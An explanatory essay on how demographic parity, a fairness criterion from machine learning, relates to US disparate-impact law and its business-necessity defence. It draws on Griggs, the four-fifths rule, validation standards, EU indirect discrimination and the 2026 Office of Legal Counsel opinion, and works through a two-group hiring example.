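# Demographic parity as a formal version of disparate impact, and the business-necessity exception it leaves out

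## Two meanings of unequal impact: a legal test and a formula

Disparate impact is a doctrine of US anti-discrimination law. Under it, a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, more than others is unlawful unless the organisation using it can justify it. Demographic parity is a mathematical condition from research on fairness in machine learning. A decision rule meets it by giving the favourable decision to the same share of every group. Computer scientists often present demographic parity as a formal version of disparate impact, and the two sometimes share a name. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) puts both terms in the heading above its definition and notes that "disparate impact" is also a name for a failure of parity.

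Disparate impact doctrine has a business-necessity exception that demographic parity lacks. An employer whose hiring rule turns away more women than men may keep the rule if it serves a real business need and no other rule would serve that need as well with less harm. Under demographic parity, unequal hiring rates are a violation whatever the reason for them.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

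The employment version of the doctrine falls under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against discrimination at work. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) places it within a wider body of US law that also protects access to housing, education and financial services.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Suppose a warehouse manager throws away every application from a woman because he thinks of the work as a man's job. He has violated Title VII in the U.S. Code, which forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". If he instead let women apply but made only them pass a lifting test, that would also be disparate treatment, even if the test predicted very well who could do the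 work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) jointly with three other federal bodies. Under these guidelines, an employer cannot impose even a well-founded standard on one group if other applicants did not have to meet it.

Disparate impact does not require such a difference in treatment. Suppose the warehouse instead requires every worker to be at least 175 centimetres tall. The manager applies the rule equally to everyone and may never have thought about sex, but far more women than men are too short. The Supreme Court has described such practices as neutral on their face although they "fall more harshly on one group than another", a definition that appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).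 A woman who sues over the height rule does not have to prove that the manager meant to keep women out.

Whether the height rule is lawful depends on the work. If staff must take boxes from a high shelf and only tall people can reach them, the firm can plead business necessity, the defence that a practice with unequal effects is related to the job or serves another legitimate business need. If a shorter person with a step stool could do the work just as well, the firm could drop the rule and buy stools. That would be a less discriminatory alternative, meaning an available practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. A court considers the disparity first, then the necessity, then the alternatives. The manager who threw away women's applications cannot use the defence, because Title VII does not allow it against a claim of intentional discrimination.

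The Supreme Court first read disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the test for disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991.

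Parts of the federal government are now challenging the doctrine. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch from inside the Justice Department, issued an opinion concluding that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. The opinion calls that reading a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate", in effect accusing the EEOC of enforcing something close to demographic parity with exceptions. The opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, as National Law Review reported, and the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised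 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing the guidelines would not change the test in the statute, because only Congress can do that.

### Selection rates, base rates and labels

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision, such as a job, a loan, a tenancy or a promotion. If 200 women apply to the warehouse and the firm hires 30 of them, the selection rate for women is 15%.

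The selection rate counts only people who apply, so it can miss those whom a rule deters from applying. If the firm prints its height minimum in the job advertisement, most short people will not apply, and the men and women who do may have similar selection rates even though the rule keeps out more women. Under the EEOC guidelines, a small difference in selection rates can still count against an employer whose actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) raises the same concern about statistical models. A fairness check that covers only the people a model scores can miss unfairness in the process that determines whom it scores.

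A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict, such as being able to do the job. It describes the applicants and can differ widely from the selection rate, which describes what the employer did. For example, a firm with few vacancies might hire 10% of a group in which 70% could do the job.

Employers and lenders rarely observe the true outcome for everyone. They have a label, the recorded outcome that they train a model to predict, and it may differ from the truth. Mitchell and colleagues discuss models that help judges decide whether to release people before trial. The judge cares about crime, but the data record re-arrest, so a group whom the police arrest more readily for the same conduct will look more criminal than it is. Similarly, many records of past loan repayment cover only formal banks and miss repayments of informal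 loans, which immigrant communities have historically used more. Some people have no label, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and an employer never learns how an applicant it rejected would have performed. Any base rate calculated from labels is therefore an estimate, and the error may be larger for one group than for another.

### The formula for demographic parity

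Loftus and colleagues write their definitions with three symbols. A is the protected attribute, such as sex, and its possible values, here a and b, stand for the groups. Y is the true outcome. In hiring, Y = 1 for an applicant who can do the job and Y = 0 for one who cannot. Ŷ, pronounced "Y-hat", is the prediction of Y. If the employer hires everyone it predicts can do the job, Ŷ = 1 also means the applicant gets the job.

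The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that an applicant gets the job, given that the applicant belongs to group a. In other words, it is the selection rate of group a. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is the requirement that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

With more than two groups, every group must have the same selection rate. Rejection rates are then equal too, since the two rates add up to 100% within each group. Statistically, Ŷ is independent of A, so knowing only an applicant's group would not help anyone guess whether the applicant got the job.

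Selection rates in real data almost never match exactly, so analysts usually measure how far a rule departs from parity. They can subtract one rate from the other, in which case parity means that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) = 0.

Or they can divide one by the other, usually the lower rate by the higher. If group b has the lower rate, parity means that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = 1.

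The difference and the ratio both show when selection rates are equal, but they can give different measures of how unequal the rates are. Selection rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten percentage points and have a ratio of 0.89. Rates of 15% and 5% also differ by ten points, but their ratio is 0.33. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts acceptances or rejections. If a landlord accepts 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98, which is close to parity, but the landlord rejects 4% of the second group and only 2% of the first.

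US agencies compare selection rates by their ratio and allow some difference between groups. Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC guidelines, they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of a problem. An employer that selects 50% of men and 45% of women violates demographic parity but passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.9. The test is only a rule of thumb, and the guidelines let agencies disregard a larger gap when it rests on small numbers. If a firm hires five of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 0.8, which is enough to pass.

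### A disparity and its justification

The equation for demographic parity does not include Y. An analyst can check the condition knowing only who applied, which group each applicant belongs to and who got the job. Who could do the job, why the employer chose its rule and what other rules it might have used do not affect the result. The check shows whether a disparity exists and how large it is.

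Regulators call that finding "adverse impact", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2009) defines as a "substantially different rate of selection" that works to a group's disadvantage. The law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses that an adverse impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory. According to a heading in the EEOC guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact "constitutes discrimination unless justified". Demographic parity also treats unequal selection rates as discrimination, but it leaves out the exception for justified procedures. Ekstrand and colleagues, writing for computer scientists, add in a footnote that showing a disparate impact is only the first step in winning a lawsuit.

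A court that hears a disparate-impact claim must therefore decide whether the employer can justify a disparity, while a demographic parity check shows only whether a disparity exists. The question is how well such a formula can substitute for the legal doctrine, and what mistakes people will make if they rely on it.

Enforcing parity can also conflict with the ban on disparate treatment. Suppose women score lower than men on a hiring test, and the employer evens out the selection rates by giving women a lower pass mark. Two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions because of their sex. Loftus and colleagues warn that demographic parity can often require treating similar people unequally in this way, and that the law sometimes prohibits it. Title VII prohibits it here, because it bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on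 the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also provides that nothing in it requires an employer to prefer any group because of a numerical imbalance in the workforce.

Replacing the test with a different one that everyone takes is more contested. The EEOC guidelines permit an employer to switch procedures to eliminate adverse impact, provided that the new procedure is lawful and as closely related to the job as possible. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

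### The two-group example

The examples from here on use an invented employer that receives 1,000 applications from group A (A = a in the notation above) and 1,000 from group B (A = b). Nobody can do the job without a certificate, which 750 applicants in group A and 500 in group B hold. In both groups, 80% of certificate holders can do the job. So 0.8 × 750 = 600 applicants in group A can do it, and 0.8 × 500 = 400 in group B. The base rates are 60% and 40%.

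The employer can hire everyone its hiring rule selects, and it is considering two rules. One is an ability test that selects every applicant who can do the job and nobody else. That comes to 600 people from group A and 400 from group B.

The other is a diploma rule, which selects every applicant with a school diploma. In group A, 600 applicants have one, and in group B, 400 do. Within each group, the diploma is unrelated to the certificate and to ability, so 60% of the 600 people selected from group A are able, or 360, and 40% of the 400 selected from group B are able, or 160.

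| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold the certificate | 750 | 500 |
| Able to do the job | 600 | 400 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Ability test: number selected | 600 | 400 |
| Ability test: able among those selected | 600 | 400 |
| Diploma rule: number selected | 600 | 400 |
| Diploma rule: able among those selected | 360 | 160 |

Unlike in real hiring, the test in the example is perfect and the employer knows exactly which applicants are able, so the label and the true outcome are the same. The example leaves open why fewer people in group B hold the certificate.

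## How a disparate-impact claim is decided

Congress set out the test for a disparate-impact claim in section 2000e-2(k) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice. Most of this test comes from Supreme Court cases of the 1970s and 1980s, although Congress disagreed with the Court about which side should prove what.

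### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* was about a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the company had openly discriminated before 1965 by employing Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When it dropped that policy in 1965, it began requiring a high school education for transfers out of Labor. On July 2 of that year, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing employees who had not finished high school qualify for a transfer by passing tests instead. The pass marks would have excluded about half of all high school graduates.

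Black people were much less likely than white people to meet these requirements. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used for transfers. Neither set of figures described Duke Power's own applicants, but the Court accepted that the requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate.

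The lower courts had found that the company did not adopt the requirements to discriminate. It even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that were "unrelated to measuring job capability". Duke Power had never properly studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted performance. A vice-president testified only that the company thought the requirements would improve its workforce in general. White employees hired before the company required diplomas continued to do their jobs well and win promotions without them.

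The Court therefore ruled against Duke Power. It called business necessity the "touchstone" and required employers to show that a requirement has a "manifest relationship" to the job. It also said Congress had not meant "to guarantee a job to every person regardless of qualifications".

After *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), even if an employer justified its test, a plaintiff could show that another selection method would also serve the employer's interests "without a similarly undesirable racial effect". The Court regarded such an alternative as evidence that the employer was using its test as a "pretext" for discrimination.

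Spiropoulos writes in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action* that the cases after *Griggs* at first placed a heavy burden on employers, but later ones changed direction. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) helped employers in two ways. The case concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. An appeals court had treated that contrast as enough to require a justification from the employer. The Supreme Court disagreed, the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, because employers who had to justify every imbalance in their workforce might see racial quotas as their only protection. The Court also required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice responsible for the imbalance.

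The Court also changed the burden of proof, so that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason and the plaintiff had to persuade the judge that the reason was not good enough. This matters most in close cases, such as when the employer's expert testifies that a test predicts performance, the plaintiff's expert testifies that it does not, and the judge finds them equally convincing. Under Wards Cove the employer would win, because the plaintiff had failed to persuade the judge.

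The Civil Rights Act of 1991 moved that burden back to the employer, so the plaintiff would now win the same case. The Act kept the requirement that the plaintiff identify a specific practice.

### Proving that a practice causes a disparity

If a firm screens résumés, gives a test and then holds interviews, a plaintiff must normally show which of these stages turns away more of one group. Congress allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis", for example because a manager weighs several qualities at once and keeps no record of how. If the employer proves that the practice did not cause the disparity, the case ends there and the employer does not have to justify the practice.

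An employer's practice can cause a disparity even if the employer did not create the underlying difference between groups. In Griggs, the Court attributed the gap in test results to the inferior education that Black workers had received in segregated schools. Duke Power did not run those schools, but it chose to make schooling and test scores conditions of the job, so it had to defend them. The Office of Legal Counsel argues for a stricter standard, under which plaintiffs must show that the practice itself, rather than "external factors", caused the disparity.

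The evidence is mostly statistical, and the result can depend on which population the plaintiff uses for comparison. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a claim that the fire service in Brooklyn hires too few women. The plaintiff could compare the firefighters with the residents of Brooklyn, where they work, or of all New York City, where they come from. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. A computer scientist who receives a finished dataset may not notice that somebody has already chosen the population.

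Scholars have disagreed about whether white people and men can bring disparate-impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel says they can, citing the Court's statement in *Griggs* that Title VII forbids preference for "any group, minority or majority". In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that courts may not hold majority-group plaintiffs to a higher standard, but that case was about disparate treatment.

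### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The four-fifths rule began as a way for federal agencies to decide which employers to investigate. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that several agencies enforced employment discrimination law and had issued different guidelines on hiring tests. In the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the agencies agreed that an employer would have to show that a test was valid only if the test had an adverse impact. To identify adverse impact, they chose the four-fifths ratio as a "practical device" for finding serious discrepancies. Because validating a test was expensive, employers had a strong incentive to keep their ratios above four-fifths.

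The agencies never meant the ratio to decide whether an employer had broken the law, and they said in the guidelines that it was not for resolving individual complaints. Courts have generally not adopted it as their test. A ratio below 0.8 is sometimes enough to require an employer to justify its practice, and employers with ratios above 0.8 can still face claims.

One reason is that the ratio does not depend on how many people applied. This is a problem even when a firm makes more than a handful of hires. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, a firm has 100 applicants of each sex and hires 30 men and 20 women, so the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67.

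Courts therefore ask whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. They use methods such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, commonly with a cutoff of 10%, 5% or 1%. By a chi-squared test, if hiring at this firm were unrelated to sex, there would be about a 10% probability of a gap at least as large as the one between its men and women. That is above the 5% cutoff, so the firm might not have a statistically significant disparity even though it fails the four-fifths rule.

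With very large numbers, a gap in selection rates can pass the four-fifths rule and still be statistically significant. Suppose an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's, which passes the rule, but chance would almost never produce such a gap among so many people. Some courts also ask whether a statistically significant gap is big enough to matter in practice, and they may use the four-fifths ratio to decide. The guidelines let agencies act on a ratio above 0.8 if the gap is significant both statistically and practically.

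These calculations help a court judge whether the plaintiff has made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough that the employer must justify its practice.

### Justifying the practice

During the debate over Title VII, some senators feared that it would ban any test on which white applicants did better than Black applicants, even if the business needed the test. An Illinois hearing examiner had recently seemed to suggest such a rule in a case against Motorola. The bill's supporters assured these senators that employers could continue to use job-related tests. Congress then added a provision allowing "any professionally developed ability test" that an employer did not design, intend or use to discriminate. Duke Power later argued that this provision protected its tests. The Court disagreed, reading the provision to cover only job-related tests.

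The employer has to prove that relationship, usually with a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of validity:

- Criterion-related validity means that results on the test predict, or correlate with, important parts of how people work. A call centre could compare applicants' test scores with how many customers' problems they later solve.
- Content validity means that the test contains a representative sample of the job. A firm hiring a typist could ask applicants to type.
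- Construct validity means that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well. A firm that wants patient nursery staff would need evidence both that its test measures patience and that patient staff do the job better.

The reliability of a criterion-related validity study depends on its measures of job performance. The call centre has no such measures for the applicants it rejected, and those for its employees will be misleading if it sends some of them harder calls than others.

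Courts and agencies disagree about how strong the employer's evidence must be. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would require only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Courts have long treated the guidelines' methods as an accepted way to prove business necessity, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Without the guidelines, employers could not be sure that a court would still accept a study that followed them. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, although it still requires federal employment practices to be job-related.

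Congress does not require employers to justify one kind of rule, a ban on employing people who currently and knowingly use illegal drugs, even if the ban excludes more of one group than another. A plaintiff can challenge such a ban only by proving that the employer adopted or applied it with an intent to discriminate.

### Offering an alternative

If the employer justifies its practice, the burden returns to the plaintiff. Suppose a firm's written exam predicts performance but produces a large disparity. The plaintiff might present data showing that a practical exercise predicts performance equally well with a smaller disparity. The plaintiff must also show that the firm refuses to adopt the exercise.

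The firm might reply that the exercise takes an hour of a supervisor's time for each applicant, while the exam costs almost nothing. The Office of Legal Counsel would accept that reply. It cites *Wards Cove*, in which the Court required an alternative to be "equally effective" and counted "the cost or other burdens" against it. But Congress told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the *Wards Cove* standard does not apply. The firm could answer that the words about cost come from an earlier opinion, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), but only a plurality of the justices joined that part of *Watson*, so it has less authority than a majority opinion.

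### Housing and the warning against liability for statistics alone

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against discrimination in housing. For example, a landlord who sets a minimum income for tenants might have to justify the rule if it excludes more families of one race than of another.

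The Court also warned that imposing liability "based solely on a showing of a statistical disparity" could raise "serious constitutional questions", because landlords and developers might adopt racial quotas to avoid liability. It therefore told lower courts to require strong proof that the policy caused the disparity, and to give defendants room to explain the "valid interest" the policy serves. A court may reject a justification only after finding that the plaintiff has shown an available alternative that has less disparate impact and meets the defendant's legitimate needs. The Court cautioned judges that a remedial order imposing racial targets could also raise constitutional questions.

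The Office of Legal Counsel relies on these limits to argue that disparate-impact liability should apply only to practices likely to reflect intentional discrimination. That argument goes further than the limits, which the Court announced while extending the doctrine to another statute. But the warning would apply directly to a law requiring demographic parity, because a defendant would then be liable for its selection rates alone.

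### The ability test and the diploma rule

Suppose group membership in the two-group example is a protected trait, and a rejected applicant from group B sues. The ability test and the diploma rule each select 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, so both fail the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points, so the actual difference of 20 points is far too large to be an accident. The employer hires by only one rule, whichever it chooses, so the plaintiff can show that a particular practice causes the disparity.

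The employer can easily justify the ability test, because it never makes a mistake about who can do the job.

The diploma rule is harder to defend. Of the 1,000 people it selects, 520 can do the job, compared with 480 of the 1,000 it rejects. This difference appears only because group A has both more diploma holders and more able applicants. Whether or not they have a diploma, 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B can do the job. The employer could expect to find just as many able people by randomly drawing 600 names from group A and 400 from group B. So a diploma helps the employer predict ability only by indicating which group an applicant probably belongs to, and an employer may not prefer applicants for that reason. The employer's defence therefore fails, and the plaintiff wins without having to suggest an alternative.

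To defeat the ability test, the plaintiff would need to show that an alternative would narrow the gap in selection rates and serve the employer's needs equally well. Any other way of selecting from the same applicants that narrowed the gap would reject some people in group A who can do the job, or hire some people in group B who cannot. The plaintiff could instead propose that the employer help applicants from both groups earn the certificate before they take the test. That might narrow the gap, but it would cost money, and the court would have to decide whether it served the employer's needs equally well. If the plaintiff cannot show that it would, the employer may keep the ability test, even though it produces the same selection rates as the unlawful diploma rule.

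## How strict business necessity is

Most real hiring rules predict job performance better than the diploma rule but less well than the ability test. A court has to decide how well a rule must predict performance to excuse a disparity.

If courts almost never accepted a justification, an employer could avoid liability only by keeping its selection rates about equal across groups, and the law would come close to requiring demographic parity. If courts accepted almost any reason, a plaintiff could win only by showing that the reason was a cover for intentional discrimination, and the law would forbid little beyond disparate treatment. The standards courts and agencies have proposed lie between these extremes.

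A third rule for the two-group example helps compare them. Suppose the employer selects only applicants who earned their certificate with distinction, 250 in group A and 100 in group B. The selection rates are 25% and 10%, a ratio of 0.4. In both groups, 90% of the people with a distinction can do the job. Among the other certificate holders, 375 of 500 in group A and 310 of 400 in group B can do it, or 76% overall. A distinction is a useful sign of ability, but most certificate holders without one can also do the job.

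### What Congress left open

Congress did not define business necessity in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It declared that it was codifying the concept as the Supreme Court had used it in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It also told courts to disregard everything its members had said about the term except one short memorandum, which on this point only repeats the declaration.

The earlier decisions differ on how strict business necessity is. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. Together, these limits would have excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. The Court wrote that such a practice must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance". Alabama argued that guards needed to be strong, but it offered no evidence linking strength to height and weight,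 and the Court noted that the state could have tested strength directly.

Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer*, the Court allowed a ban on employing anyone who took methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, even in jobs where safety was not at stake. The Court considered it enough that the ban "significantly served" safety and efficiency, even if those goals did not require it. It also doubted that the plaintiffs had shown a disparity, so its remarks on justification carry less weight. Still, an employer defending the distinction rule would cite *Beazer* against a rejected applicant who relied on *Dothard*.

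### Minimum qualifications

The strictest well-known reading comes from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1991, about 60% of men and 12% of women passed. The trial judge accepted the authority's evidence that fitter officers performed better, but the appeals court found it insufficient. It held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for the successful performance of the job". Evidence that fitter officers perform better does not show that people just below the cutoff would fail as officers.

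The authority won when the case returned to the appeals court in 2002. By then it could show that people who passed the run met the physical standards for the job 70% to 90% of the time, while those who failed met them only 5% to 20% of the time. The distinction rule has no such support, because 76% of the certificate holders it rejects can do the job. The employer could require the certificate alone, since nobody can do the job without one. That rule would select 75% of group A and 50% of group B, so even the Third Circuit's test allows large differences in selection rates.

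A minimum qualification is harder to identify when the employer is worried about a rare event. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), a company driving disabled passengers for SEPTA, the Philadelphia-area transit authority, dismissed a Black trainee, Douglas El, after discovering a 40-year-old murder conviction from when he was 15. SEPTA barred anyone who had ever committed a violent crime. Because the policy concerned risk to passengers rather than ability to drive, the Third Circuit asked whether it accurately distinguished applicants who posed an unacceptable risk from those who did not. The judges had doubts about a lifetime ban, but El lost because SEPTA had presented experts on reoffending and he had presented none. They indicated that he could have reached a jury with expert evidence that the risk eventually falls to that of an ordinary person.

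Other courts have relaxed the standard when hiring the wrong person could lead to deaths. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), the Tenth Circuit reasoned that employers should have a lighter burden in such cases, and it let United require 500 hours of flying experience and a college degree.

### Objective justification in the European Union

EU law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is "objectively justified by a legitimate aim" and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives apply the same test to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

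The wording goes back to *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women, from its pension scheme. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The European Court of Justice told the German court to check whether the exclusion met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and was necessary for that purpose.

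This test is stricter than the American one in two respects. A European employer must prove that its practice is necessary, including that nothing less harmful would have worked, whereas in the United States the plaintiff must prove that a less harmful alternative exists. European courts may also find even a necessary practice unlawful if it does too much harm for the good it achieves. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had hung the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground to prevent tampering, but placed them within reach elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that even if nothing else would stop the tampering, the Bulgarian court would have to weigh that aim against the harm to residents, whom the practice stigmatised and prevented from reading their own meters.

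Cost is also a weaker justification in Europe than in the United States. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the Court of Justice held that an employer could not justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would be more expensive. If the employer in the example used distinctions only to avoid the expense of testing every certificate holder, it would probably lose in Europe. In the United States, it could argue that testing them all was not an equally effective alternative.

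### Validation under the Uniform Guidelines

An employer can validate a practice under the Uniform Guidelines without proving that everyone it rejects would fail at the job. To show criterion-related validity, it could compare the later performance of staff with and without a distinction. Under the guidelines, the relationship between distinctions and performance should ordinarily be statistically significant at the 5% level. For content validity, the employer could show that the certificate exam consists of tasks from the job. For construct validity, it would need evidence that a distinction reflects a trait such as diligence, and that the trait matters for this work.

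The distinction rule might well pass, since people with distinctions are more often capable, but the cutoff could still be a problem. Under the guidelines, cutoff scores should also normally be "consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force", and an employer that rejects 685 capable certificate holders may be demanding more than that.

By the Office of Legal Counsel's count, the guidelines treat 34 items of evidence as essential for documenting a study of criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. The office argues that these requirements discourage employers from trying new methods and draw them into lawsuits over whether a study was good enough.

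Industrial psychologists, who carry out such studies, have defended the guidelines. Their professional society, SIOP (2025), warned that without the guidelines "merit" could mean whatever an individual manager believed it meant. It also cited research spanning 85 years that found productivity gains of 20% to 50% from well-designed, validated selection procedures. Those gains give employers a good reason to validate their tests, but they don't show how many employers would stop validating them if the guidelines disappeared.

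### The 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 would move business necessity close to the lenient extreme. The Constitution prohibits the federal government from discriminating by race and, in the Office's view, from pressuring private employers to do so. Congress could not order companies to hire by racial quota, so the Office reasons that Congress also cannot expose them to lawsuits they can avoid only by using one.

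The next premise is that disparate-impact liability creates this pressure. According to the Office, nearly every employer is at risk because nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact claim, the city discarded the results, and firefighters who had done well lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment, because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost the disparate-impact case.

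The Office then says that this pressure depends on how strict the defence is. An employer has a reason to even out its numbers before anyone sues if business necessity is hard to prove, but can keep a sensible test and ignore the numbers if the defence is easy to prove. The Office concludes that a stringent defence would turn the doctrine into a "quota or proportionality requirement".

To avoid this constitutional problem, the Office looks for another meaning of "business necessity." It notes that lawyers have long used "necessary" for things that are merely useful, citing an 1819 Supreme Court decision on the powers of Congress. It also draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office would likewise use disparate impact only to detect practices likely to conceal intentional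 discrimination, which is less likely when an employer has a rational reason for its rule.

On this view, a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can lead to liability. Making the workforce more racially diverse does not count as a valid purpose. The Office also says the plaintiff loses if the parties can reasonably disagree about whether an alternative would cost more or work less well, which prevents plaintiffs from using alternatives to impose a stricter standard indirectly.

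The distinction rule would pass easily, and the diploma rule might pass too. The plaintiff could produce the figures against the diploma rule, but would have to overcome a presumption in the employer's favour and show that nobody could plausibly connect a diploma with the job.

### Replies to the opinion

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published on July 1. They reject the premise that Title VII is only about motive. Since 1964 the statute has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. The officials also argue that presuming tests to be job-related contradicts the statute and Supreme Court precedent. Congress requires the employer to demonstrate that its practice is job-related "for the position in question", which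 is hard to reconcile with presuming that SAT scores are relevant to jobs in general.

They also object to the use of *Ricci*. The idea of a coming conflict between disparate impact and the Constitution comes from a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone. The majority dealt with a conflict within Title VII itself by letting an employer take race-conscious action only when it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. They add that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw congressional districts and has little to do with neutral hiring rules.

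The officials also complain that the Office offered no evidence that the doctrine pushes employers into race-based decisions. This happened to one city in *Ricci*, and Raghavan and Kim's history of the four-fifths rule supports part of the Office's case, since the cost of validation gave employers a strong incentive to keep their ratios above 0.8. But an employer can raise its ratio by recruiting more widely or by dropping a useless requirement, whereas a quota would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment, the kind of claim New Haven lost in *Ricci*. The constitutional argument depends heavily on how often employers nevertheless resort to racial balancing, which is an empirical question.

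*Griggs* also poses a problem for the Office, which would now presume that Duke Power's diploma and test requirements were job-related. The Office replies that the circumstances of the case suggested intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without relying on intent.

Even *Wards Cove*, which Congress partly overturned for being too favourable to employers, did not accept every justification. The Court did not require a practice to be essential, but it held that "a mere insubstantial justification" would not be enough, because employers could then discriminate through spurious rules that seemed neutral. Congress wrote a more lenient defence into the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which lets an employer defend a practice that falls harder on older workers by proving that it relied on "reasonable factors other than age". In *Smith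 v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court contrasted that defence with business necessity. If business necessity also required only a reasonable practice, the difference in wording would have little effect.

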